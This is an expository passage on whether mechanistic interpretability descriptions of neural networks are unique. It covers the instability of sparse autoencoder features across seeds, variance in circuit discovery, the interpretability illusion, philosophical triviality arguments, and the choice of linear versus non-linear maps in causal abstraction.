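Nobody can check every possible description of a language model, but researchers can run the same method on the model twice and compare the results. They have done this most often with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers often interpret each feature as a concept the model uses. The autoencoder's training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. If the features really belong to the model, changing the seed should have little effect on them.

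Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders from different random seeds on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order. They paired features across the two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in an autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight.

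Some of the features without partners were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted quite accurately when it would be active. Its best match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a feature would appear in another autoencoder.

Larger dictionaries are less reproducible. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features matched across seeds in autoencoders with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. Some of the drop may be because the largest autoencoders could use 64 features at a time instead of 32. Paulo and Belrose found that increasing either the dictionary size or the number of features used at a time reduces the overlap between seeds.

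The results of the most detailed study are more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders that differed only in seed on one layer of GPT-2, another small language model. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They found that 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. The unstable features were active less often, tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, and contributed little to the autoencoder's accuracy. With more training, their share fell to about 8% and levelled off. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it rebuilt the activations less accurately.

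Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, taken together, span nearly the same space of directions in every run. The runs may therefore be describing the same space with different sets of directions. They tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which they crowded into a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models.

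There is some theory behind this. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the activations as

h = Dz + noise,

where D holds the true features and z records how strongly each is present. A dictionary is identifiable if training recovers D and z up to the order and scale of the features. Classical results guarantee this when the true features are close enough to perpendicular. The survey considers that unlikely in large language models, whose features are highly correlated. It describes work that retrains the language model itself to keep its features perpendicular, which can make a dictionary unique, but only for the altered model.

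The structuralist standard counts only what all equally good descriptions share, so the stable features and the shared space are good candidates for objectivity, but the individual unstable features are not. Stability still needs to be checked against a control. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but an automatic system could still find plausible-looking explanations for the features that remained.

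### Circuits that change with the data and the settings

Automated circuit discovery has a similar problem. The usual methods estimate how much the model's output would change if a connection carried its value from an altered input. They average these estimates over many examples and keep the connections with the largest effects. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, redrew the examples 100 times and compared the resulting circuits, using three language models and three standard tasks. The overlap between circuits, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, averaged 0.561. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.799.

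Changing the method's settings could alter the circuit far more. On the task of completing a range of years with a later year, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared connections out of 35. Yet both circuits' answers differed from the model's in roughly 20% of cases. Another comparison produced an overlap of 0.071, but those circuits' answers differed from the model's 69% of the time, which suggests that both were poor descriptions of the model rather than equally good alternatives.

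Méloux, Portet and Peyrard point out that unstable results are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, because noise from small samples and rough approximations could also cause them. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reduced the variation between samples by scoring connections better, so at least part of that variation came from the method.

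Wu, Tonin and Cevher could not remove the variation between phrasings. In GPT-2, prompts about subject-verb agreement fell into two groups according to their sentence template, and the circuits for the two groups shared almost no connections. If the model really handles the templates differently, these circuits describe separate mechanisms rather than being rival descriptions of one behaviour, and it is wrong to speak of "the circuit for agreement". This result is hard to reconcile with the high overlap under paraphrase in the other study, possibly because Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a circuit for each prompt separately, while the other study averaged over whole datasets, which can hide such differences.

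*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) concluded from 75 circuits in five Pythia models that circuits can also differ in structure and still do the same job. Low overlap between two circuits is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it does not establish that they are conflicting explanations.

### The dispute over the interpretability illusion

A location sometimes passes an intervention test even though the network does not normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. It can arise when researchers change activations along a single direction, as they often do in distributed alignment search.

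The arithmetic is easy to follow in a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. One layer has two units, h1 = x and h2 = 0, and a separate connection carries x past the layer. The output is

y = 2·h2 + x.

The rest of the network doesn't use h1, and h2 is always 0, so the layer normally contributes nothing to the output. We can use a direction that points equally along h1 and h2 to transfer the value from a run on x = 5 into a run on x = 1. The two runs differ by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2, and the intervention splits this difference between the units, adding 2 to each. The layer becomes 3, 2 and the output becomes 4 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The same happens with any pair of inputs, so the direction gets a score of 100%. If we instead copy both units in full, the layer becomes 5, 0 and the output stays at 1.

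The direction works by combining two unrelated units, a disconnected unit h1 that varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and a dormant unit h2 that could affect the output but never varies. Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in a language model choosing which of two names completes a sentence. They argue that it should be common, because many directions in a typical layer have no effect on later layers. It could also explain why changing weights that don't store a fact can still edit that fact in the model.

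They also mention that the layer might really contain two representations of the variable whose effects normally cancel out, and that the intervention might separate them. They think this is unlikely, since it would have to be true of nearly every such layer. They don't reject the method altogether. In the same task, they found a direction elsewhere in the model that did carry the information, and they supported this finding with further experiments on the mechanism.

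Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, who had developed and used distributed alignment search, replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, one of Wu and colleagues' arguments is that the method's explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) similarly reports their view that such effects can be meaningful. The argument Méloux and colleagues report concerns what an intervention will do, whereas Makelov and colleagues want to know which parts of the network produce its ordinary behaviour. In the tiny network, intervening on the direction controls the output, but it would be false to say that the network uses that direction to copy its input.

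Méloux and colleagues consider the debate resolved once each side states its aims. That settles whether the direction is useful, but anyone explaining ordinary behaviour still needs to know whether the model normally uses it. One check is to compare the direction's effect with that of patching the whole layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that in the name task, patching the illusory direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. But the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at its location. A larger effect from the part than from the whole therefore suggests that a direction is illusory but doesn't prove it. Looking for unusually large activations can't settle the question either, because a dormant pathway can respond to changes of normal size.

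### Do small networks prove anything?

The complete searches used networks with a handful of units and a task with four possible inputs, so a sceptic can fairly object that a description had few chances to be wrong. Language models face far more varied inputs. The number of alternative descriptions also fell when networks had several tasks, which suggests that a network with many tasks might have fewer alternatives for each one. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to larger networks, but reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale should show why. Their finding that the number of alternatives grew with network size supports this reply. Their result from the digit classifier is weaker support, because the part they searched was still tiny.

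In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) provides more direct evidence by exhaustively searching a small part of a real language model. The model was given two-step questions, such as who is the uncle of the main character in *The Lion King*, where the first step leads to Simba and the second to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. In most cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the correct one, but replacing twelve random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve selected neurons.

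The whole group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preference had between four and eight neurons, depending on the model. Often there were two subsets with no neurons in common, each of which could change the preference on its own. Among questions where the whole group worked, this happened for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. It seemed more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data.

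These findings differ from those in the XOR networks, because two groups of neurons can each be enough to change an answer without implying competing accounts of how the model reached it, just as either of two switches may turn off a lamp. But they do undermine claims that one particular group of neurons is responsible, and they come from models that weren't built for the experiment.

Yavuz also shows how a group of neurons can look important for the wrong reason. Setting twelve neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the values of the same twelve with their values from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. The neurons held nearly constant values that the model needed for all the questions, so there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular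 city.

For large models, the evidence supports caution more than it supports a general theorem. Failing to find a rival description of a model with billions of weights is weak evidence that none exists, especially if the search covered only a few algorithms that someone thought of.

### Stating what would make a description unique

A researcher who claims to have found the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, which is why *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats identifiability as a precondition for such claims. Since the tests don't guarantee it by themselves, further assumptions have to do part of the work. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers should state these assumptions whenever they make causal claims, as is normal in econometrics. They propose five steps:

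1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the method that is supposed to establish it.
3. List the assumptions that the method needs, with the reasons for believing each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, analyse what happens if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions were false.

The assumptions depend on the method. Researchers who base a claim on swapping activations usually assume that the swap doesn't open a dormant pathway and that the circuit includes every relevant route to the output. Those who base a claim on an autoencoder assume that its dictionary recovers the model's own features and not one of many alternatives, which they can test. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were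 missing from a smaller one.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Eight supported a causal claim at least partly with a good test score, without separately explaining why the score supported it. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and one person judged them, so the counts can't show how common the practice is. They also had two people assess 30 papers and again found no such section. This adds little, because the assessors read only titles, abstracts and basic details, which wouldn't include a whole section. The assessors also often disagreed on whether an informal remark about limitations counts as partial disclosure.

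Listing assumptions could become a formality, as Lin and Liu recognise, and it doesn't make any description unique. It is useful because other people can see which assumption to attack. For the hand-wired network, anyone claiming that only the two-variable algorithm passes would have to assume, among other things, that the variables sit in the first layer. Without that assumption, the algorithm that looks for a lone mismatch passes too.

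## How much freedom the map may have

Most researchers who look for an algorithm in a trained network allow only simple maps, such as rotations. Without a limit like this, almost any algorithm fits almost any network. Philosophers encountered the same problem decades ago when they asked whether rocks and walls implement computations.

### Rocks and walls

An early theory held that a physical system carries out a computation if one can map its physical states to the computation's states so that the two sequences match. Hilary Putnam, who had helped develop this theory, attacked it in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves among a limited number of states by fixed rules. Outside influences such as gravity constantly reach the rock, so its exact microscopic state never repeats.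 Suppose the automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. We watch the rock for four seconds and label its states in the first and third seconds "A" and those in the second and fourth "B". Under this labelling, the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. If the automaton goes through A, A, B, B instead, we only have to change the labels. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that Ian Hinckfuss had put forward a version of the argument earlier.

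John Searle argued more broadly in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that a system computes only relative to someone who interprets it that way. He wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it had the same structure as the program, and that a big enough wall would run any program. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but thought this missed the deeper problem that nothing in physics makes a state a symbol. If he is right, the statement "this network checks whether each pair matches" partly describes a decision by the observer.

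David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that such mappings leave out most of what a program specifies. A program also determines what would happen in states that the system never enters, but Putnam's labels cover only the four seconds that occurred. Chalmers therefore required the transitions to hold counterfactually. He found that this wasn't enough, because a system with something like a clock and a dial inside it could still implement every automaton that takes no input. So he also required each state to be a list of values, with a separate part of the physical system carrying each value and the parts affecting one another according to the automaton's rules. An automaton with 100 yes-or-no values has about 10³⁰ possible states, and the right transition must follow from every one of them, so a rock would meet all these conditions only by an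 extraordinary coincidence.

Constructive abstraction has much the same requirements. We test the counterfactuals by intervening, and every high-level variable must have its own group of units. But the difficulty returns once we allow unrestricted translations, because they can create whatever parts the algorithm needs.

### A theorem about networks

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves this under five assumptions:

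1. One can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of inputs that can be any real number.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that makes the network give it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a unit for each variable in the right order and at least one unit to spare in every layer.
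5. The network solves the task.

Any algorithm that solves the same task then fits the network perfectly under some invertible map of each layer, with 100% IIA for every swap of values from real runs, including runs that themselves contained swaps. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard this as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's, because it still holds under the causal requirements that philosophers had added to block those earlier arguments.

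Real networks seem to come close to satisfying the second assumption. The paper proves that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely satisfy it when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding. In a small trained network, no two of 1.28 million random inputs produced the same set of activations, and nine repetitions gave the same result. The third assumption can fail in a language model whose last layer is too narrow for some words ever to be the top choice, though this appears rare in practice.

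The hand-wired network for matching pairs does lose information, so the theorem does not apply to it. Its first layer is 0 0 0 0 for both the input 1 1 0 0 and the input 0 0 0 0. Suppose an algorithm stores the first item in its own variable and computes the rest in one step. If we set that variable to 1, the algorithm answers yes on 1 1 0 0 and no on 0 0 0 0. But the network's first layer is the same for both inputs, so the same swap there must give the same answer for both. No map of that layer, however complicated, can get both answers right. Lost information therefore gives an objective reason to reject a description, but trained networks seldom lose it so completely.

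### How the map can contain the answers

The proof builds the map layer by layer. A finite example shows the idea. Suppose a network for matching pairs has a layer where each of the sixteen inputs produces a different activation. We number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading them as binary numbers, so 1 0 0 0 is 8 and 1 1 0 1 is 13. The map translates the layer into three coordinates, one for "first pair matches", one for "second pair matches" and a spare. All three hold the input's number. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can look up the value of either variable from its own coordinate.

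Now we transfer "second pair matches" from 1 1 0 1 into a run on 1 0 0 0:

1. The coordinates change from 8, 8, 8 to 8, 13, 8.
2. No input produces this combination, so we may translate it back into any activations that are still free.
3. According to the algorithm, the first pair differs in one input and the second pair differs in the other, so the answer should be yes.
4. We pick activations from which the network answers yes, and make them the translation of 8, 13, 8.

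Real inputs produce only 16 of the 4,096 combinations of three coordinates. We fill in the other 4,080 in the same way and reach 100% IIA. The argument also works for an infinite list of inputs, because no list can include every real number.

We compared the two match values ourselves in step 3 and wrote the result into the map, so the network doesn't have to compare them after the swap. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes the construction as a form of extreme overfitting, since it requires complete knowledge of both the network and the algorithm. The theorem establishes that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn one from examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

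### What training can find

The paper's experiments tested what ordinary training could achieve. They compared three kinds of map: assigning whole neurons to each variable, rotating the layer first, and, as the only non-linear option, passing the layer through a reversible neural network with up to ten layers.

In a small network with three layers of 16 units, trained on the matching-pairs task, the two-variable algorithm fitted much worse under rotations in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as if the network had by then merged the two variables into an answer. Under the non-linear map, the algorithm fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent change between layers depended on the choice of map. The non-linear map also reached more than 80% IIA on untrained networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

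The algorithm that stores the first item was an exception, staying at about 50% under all three kinds of map. When trained on only 1,000 interventions, the non-linear map reached over 99% on those same interventions, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55%, even on its training data. This is probably because the map was too small to hold the required table. The network also made the task harder by moving inputs that it treats alike closer together. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same two match values were about 45 times closer than the closest inputs with different match values, compared with only about twice as close before the first layer. A non-linear map can therefore still give evidence against an algorithm, but only if its size is limited.

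The same team then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a name-completion task. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and outputs the other name. With a non-linear map, the algorithm fitted models of every size perfectly when their weights were random. It also fitted the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task, although less well than before training. A model that has learned nothing still passes on the words of the sentence, and a flexible map can work out the order of the names from them.

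Simpler maps became sufficient as training went on. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers fitted almost perfectly at every stage, but maps with one or two layers did so only later. Rotations came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did. This could mean that the algorithm develops during training and that rotations reveal it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* is somewhat sympathetic to this reading but offers no formal argument for it. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task.

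Geiger, Harding and Icard take a more reassuring view of these experiments. They write that the team found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the maps, and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. That is true of the algorithm that stores the first item, but it is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores on untrained language models. During training, scores did often stay low for a long time before jumping, and the smaller Pythia models needed high-precision arithmetic. But all the language-model experiments together took only about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, so anyone who trains flexible maps can easily find misleading ones.

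### Controls on untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study and recommends a similar check for neural networks. In its demonstration, a simple probe could still predict the sentiment of film reviews with some accuracy from the activations of a language model with random weights.

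The basic control repeats the whole analysis on a network with the same design but random weights. Other controls randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained copy. Each rules out a different explanation of a good score. Twenty random networks can be enough for a test at the conventional 5% level, because the probability that the trained network would beat all of them by chance is at most 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

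An IIA score should therefore be compared with the score an untrained network gets using the same kind of map. If a trained network scores 100% and an untrained one scores 80%, training accounts for 20 points, not the 50 that a comparison with guessing would suggest. In the name task, the untrained models also scored 100%, so the trained models' perfect score was no evidence of what they had learned.

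Changing the test data restored the difference between the trained and untrained models. In the main experiment, the map's training and test data shared names but no sentences. When *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* used entirely different names for the test, the non-linear map failed on the untrained model with 410 million parameters. It remained perfect on the trained model, where a rotation also did fairly well. The map for the untrained model had probably learned about particular names rather than their order in general.

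These controls are worth the small effort, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* rightly calls passing them a low bar. They can show that a score depends on something the network learned, but not that the network learned this algorithm rather than another that fits equally well.

### The case for linear maps

To find out which maps can tell two algorithms apart, one needs networks whose algorithm is already known. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* includes such a test, with three pairs of items. The answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. One algorithm computes "the first and middle pairs both match" and "the middle and last pairs both match", then answers yes if either is true. The other computes "the middle pair matches" and "at least one outer pair matches", then answers yes if both are true. The researchers trained one network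 to carry the first algorithm's variables in chosen units of its second layer, and another to carry the second algorithm's variables. They then tested both algorithms on both networks, with these results from the second layer onwards:

| Algorithm built in | Algorithm tested | Neurons or rotations | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "either" | "either" | about 100% | about 100% |
| "either" | "both" | about 75% | almost as good |
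| "both" | "both" | about 100% | about 100% |
| "both" | "either" | about 65% | about 100% |

The simple maps identified the right algorithm each time, while the non-linear map hardly distinguished between the algorithms. This is the most direct evidence for restricting the map, but the test favoured simple maps because the researchers had placed the variables in separate units, where such maps were bound to find them. Ordinary training might leave variables in forms that only a more complex map can recover.

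The way networks compute is also a reason to prefer linear maps. A layer starts by taking weighted sums of the previous activations, so it can extract a linearly encoded value in a single step. If extracting a value takes several layers of extra computation, the network's next layer probably isn't using it in that form. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention a similar rule of thumb in neuroscience, where researchers often treat linearly readable information as a sign that later brain areas can easily use it.

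An even stricter rule would let the map use only single neurons or groups of neurons. This leaves the map almost no room to compute anything, so a wrong description is unlikely to pass the test. The rule also has some basis in the design of networks, because operations such as replacing negative values with 0 apply to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons more than arbitrary axes. Andrej Karpathy showed in 2015 that a single neuron in a language model could carry meaningful information. But neuron maps generally fitted worst in the experiments above, and the rule would exclude many good descriptions, including the correct hypothesis about the small network whose hidden layer is its inputs turned by 20 degrees.

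### Evidence of non-linear encoding

Allowing only rotations would be the same mistake if networks encode some variables non-linearly, and a few clearly do. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a size. If a symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay along the same line with different sizes, so there was no separate direction for "the third symbol" that a researcher could swap.

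Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a model trained on the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear representation of the board by looking for whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. An encoding that looks non-linear may therefore be a linear encoding of a different variable.

Language models also arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argue that such cases needn't contradict the linear hypothesis. On their reading, the hypothesis is that features add and scale, and a feature can have several dimensions. A rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle of days, even though no single direction in that plane puts the days in order from Monday to Sunday.

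Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model encodes a causal variable non-linearly. This is weaker evidence for linear maps than it might seem, because most of the searches used only linear maps and would have missed a non-linear encoding. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends deciding case by case. Researchers with independent reasons to expect a linear encoding can use only linear maps, while others have to weigh a map's fit against its complexity.

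### Charging for complexity

Researchers had the same argument earlier about probes. A simple probe may miss information that is present, but a powerful one may learn the task itself instead of extracting the answer from the activations. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed also training the same probe on arbitrary labels as a control. If it learns those easily, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the network. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected that nobody had given a reason why a non-linear network should encode information linearly, and later proposed reporting accuracy and complexity together. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov instead measured how briefly the labels can be described given the activations. No proposal won general acceptance, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* argues that causal abstraction has the same problem. Aryaman Arora and colleagues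 have already applied Hewitt and Liang's control to causal abstraction.

Penalizing a map's complexity requires a measure of complexity and a rule for weighing it against fit. One could count the map's layers, its parameters or the examples it needs, and each measure might give a different ranking. Even with an agreed measure, the theory doesn't determine whether a perfect fit with a two-layer map is better than a 90% fit with a rotation. It is safer to report the score at each level of complexity, along with the same scores for an untrained network. In the Pythia experiments, this was more informative than any single score because the untrained model needed a deeper map than the trained one.

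A limit on the map narrows the set of admissible explanations, which is one of the three choices that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to declare. Researchers should therefore state the limit as an assumption. Finding that the network implements an algorithm "under a rotation" doesn't show that it uses linear encodings, because the test could not have detected any other kind.

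### Variables the network itself uses

Limiting the shape of the map doesn't always help, since even a single direction, the simplest linear map, can produce the interpretability illusion. This suggests restricting the map instead to values that the network itself computes and passes on. Geiger, Harding and Icard contrast states native to the way a system works with states foreign to it. A table like the one with 4,096 combinations is an extreme case of the foreign kind, since it has no entry for a new input until somebody adds one.

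It is hard to say what makes a state native. Some philosophers appeal to naturalness, the idea that some groupings of states are real kinds and others are gerrymandered. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that such a standard has to come from somewhere other than interventions. The table gives us perfect control over the network's answers and lets us change one variable while leaving the others alone. If an explanation only has to let us control the network and work out what would happen if things were different, there is nothing wrong with the table.

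Others would start with what the parts of the network represent. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation", and a theory of representation might exclude mappings whose variables represent nothing. Jacqueline Harding gives three conditions for a part to represent a property: the part carries information about it, the system uses that information for the task, and the part could misrepresent it. How much these conditions exclude depends heavily on what "uses" means. Under the mapping given by the table, changing the coordinate for "second pair matches" changes the output exactly as it should, so the coordinate would count as used on a purely interventionist test.

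Using what a network's parts represent to restrict the map also risks circularity. On many theories, a part represents something because of its causal role. If the algorithm determines that role and the map determines the algorithm, a looser map creates more representations as well as more algorithms. A theory of representation can restrict the map only if it determines what a part represents in some other way, perhaps by what training shaped that part to do, and no such theory has general support.

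### Conditions for a unique description

Another approach makes the definition of abstraction stricter. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, introduce a "mechanism-level" version that compares rules as well as the results of interventions. Each rule of the algorithm must correspond to a particular arrangement of the network's components. Running those components and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map and then the rule.

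In the hand-wired network, the rule "yes if both match values agree" corresponds to the second layer and the output. The two routes give the same answer from every state an input can produce. By contrast, the circuit that computes its final answer directly from all four items seems to fail, because none of its components computes "second pair matches" from the third and fourth items alone. This supports those who deny that it runs the two-variable algorithm. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet the stricter standard.

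Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the high-level variables without first proposing an algorithm, and they prove when the result is unique. They assume that low-level variables influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. They also assume that every factor has "anchors", meaning at least one low-level variable that feeds into that factor alone and at least one that depends on that factor alone. The pattern of influences among the low-level variables then determines how they connect through the factors, except for the numbering of the factors.

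In the hand-wired network, for example, the first two units affect the second layer only through their sum, d1, and the third unit of the second layer depends on d1 alone. So d1 has both kinds of anchor, as does d2. When every input is 0 or 1, d1 is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs, so the method would pick out something very close to the variable a person would choose.

The connections alone don't determine the factors' values. Saulus and colleagues show that we can recode each factor with any reversible function and adjust the rules to compensate, without changing how the low-level system behaves. If we again assume linearity, so that every factor is a linear function of the variables that feed into it, we can change only each factor's scale and zero point, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. They have a similar result for factors with linear effects.

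Their tests on simulated systems broadly agree with the theory. The recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when at least one side of the factors was linear, and 0.63 when neither side was. But they built these systems to have anchors, and trained networks may not have them. In a standard fully connected layer, every unit influences every unit of the next layer, so one would have to decide which weak influences to ignore before any unit could count as an anchor. That decision could change the factors.

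### Whether triviality does any harm

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and doubt that it is a serious problem. In their view, every mapping of this kind supports a true claim that the network implements an algorithm, but few of these claims explain much. They think it is useful to have a minimal notion of implementation and to argue about explanation separately. When people insist that a network "doesn't really" run some algorithm, they believe, those people are judging the explanation to be bad.

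They also compare the triviality theorem with results that people usually welcome, such as Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Such results let us infer something about a system's inside from its successful behaviour. The theorem's proof could even be used to control a network by means of any suitable algorithm.

The recipe does give us control, but the description contributes nothing to it. To fill in the table, we must already know which answer we want for each combination and which activations produce it. Someone who knows that can set the activations directly, without the algorithm.

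Accepting the reply also means giving up on a single correct description. "The network implements this algorithm" becomes objectively true, but so does the same sentence about every other algorithm that solves the task and fits in the network. One way to avoid this is to include the limit on the map in the claim. "The network implements this algorithm under a rotation of its second layer" can be false, and in the experiment with three pairs it was false of the wrong algorithm. This claim is objective in that its truth doesn't depend on who is asking, although someone had to choose rotations as the limit.

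Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to leave the limit on the map open. They expect the right limit to differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks, and they judge explanations largely by whether they predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. This view accepts much of Searle's argument about implementation, since bare mappings are as easy to construct as he said. But the choice of description still isn't arbitrary, because an observer can't decide what a network will do on its next input.

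## Telling rival descriptions from compatible ones

Several descriptions of a network usually survive even when we limit the map, but they may be compatible, so it is worth checking whether they conflict before choosing among them. On the hand-wired network, at least three descriptions pass every swap: one compares both pairs, one mentions only the first pair, and one tests for exactly one mismatch.

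### Four ways for descriptions to differ

Two descriptions conflict if they predict different answers for the same state of the network. The network gives only one answer in each state, so a complete test would reject at least one of them. If both have passed the same tests, they can conflict only over states that nobody has tried, or because one of them adds that something is absent, as in "no other part stores this value". Four questions sort most cases:

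1. Can we turn one description into the other by recoding each variable separately and adjusting the rules and the map to match? Then they are the same description in different notation.
2. Can a single, more detailed description contain both as they stand? Then they describe one mechanism at different levels, or different stages of it.
3. Do they give the same job to different parts, either of which could do it alone? Then the parts are interchangeable.
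4. Do they predict different answers for some state? Then they conflict, and putting the network into that state will show that at least one is wrong.

Renumbering the neurons changes only the notation, and so does rotating the axes if the map is rotated with them. In the small network whose hidden layer rotates its inputs by 20 degrees, rotating the layer back and reading the first coordinate gives the same number as computing 0.94 h1 + 0.34 h2, and that number is the first input. The claim that h1 alone gives the first input conflicts with both descriptions and is false.

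The recoding has to treat each variable separately. In the two-variable algorithm, B1 and the answer C together determine B2, so we could rewrite the pair B1, B2 as B1, C without losing information. But flipping B1 changes the answer if we hold B2 fixed, and leaves it the same if we hold C fixed. The two versions differ in what can vary independently, so this is more than a change of notation.

Two descriptions related by a symmetry can be different even if they look like the same description in different notation. The hand-wired network stays the same if we exchange its two halves, but the exchange turns the one-variable algorithm for the first pair into one for the second pair. These are different descriptions because they concern different units. Both are true, and the symmetry gives us no reason to prefer either.

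The three descriptions of the hand-wired network fit into a longer one that covers both of its layers. The one-variable algorithm leaves out the second comparison but is consistent with it. It would become a rival only if someone added the claim that nothing in the network stores whether the second pair matches. Copying the values of the last two first-layer units from one run to another shows that this claim is false.

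Two parts of a network can be interchangeable. Suppose we add a copy of the first two units to the first layer, and the original and the copy each supply half of the signal that the second layer used to receive from the original. The network still answers all sixteen inputs correctly, even if we set either the original or the copy to 0, because half the signal is enough to register a mismatch. This gives two perfect circuits, one without the copy and one without the original. Swapping only the original or only the copy gives an IIA of 75%, because the swap can introduce a mismatch but can't remove one that the other part still signals. Swapping both together gives 100%. The original and the copy are each enough, so neither is the only place that holds the value.

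Now suppose that the second layer takes its signal only from the original. Every activation is the same as before on every input, so we can't distinguish this network from the previous one by observation. But here "the network uses the copy" and "the network uses the original" conflict. Swapping the copy gives a score of 50%, the same as doing nothing, and swapping the original gives 100%. The two readings of the XOR circuit conflict similarly, because they differ on which of two units determines the output. Overwriting one of these units would prove at least one reading wrong.

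### Levels as parts and wholes

The idea that descriptions can belong to different levels of one mechanism comes from the new mechanists, a group of philosophers including Carl Craver and William Bechtel. They hold that scientists explain what a system does by describing its parts, what each part does and how the parts work together. A part may itself be a mechanism with smaller parts. In Craver's example, a mouse navigates a water maze, its hippocampus maps the surroundings, neurons in the hippocampus strengthen their connections, and receptor molecules in those connections activate. Each step in this list goes down one level because it moves from a whole to one of its working parts.

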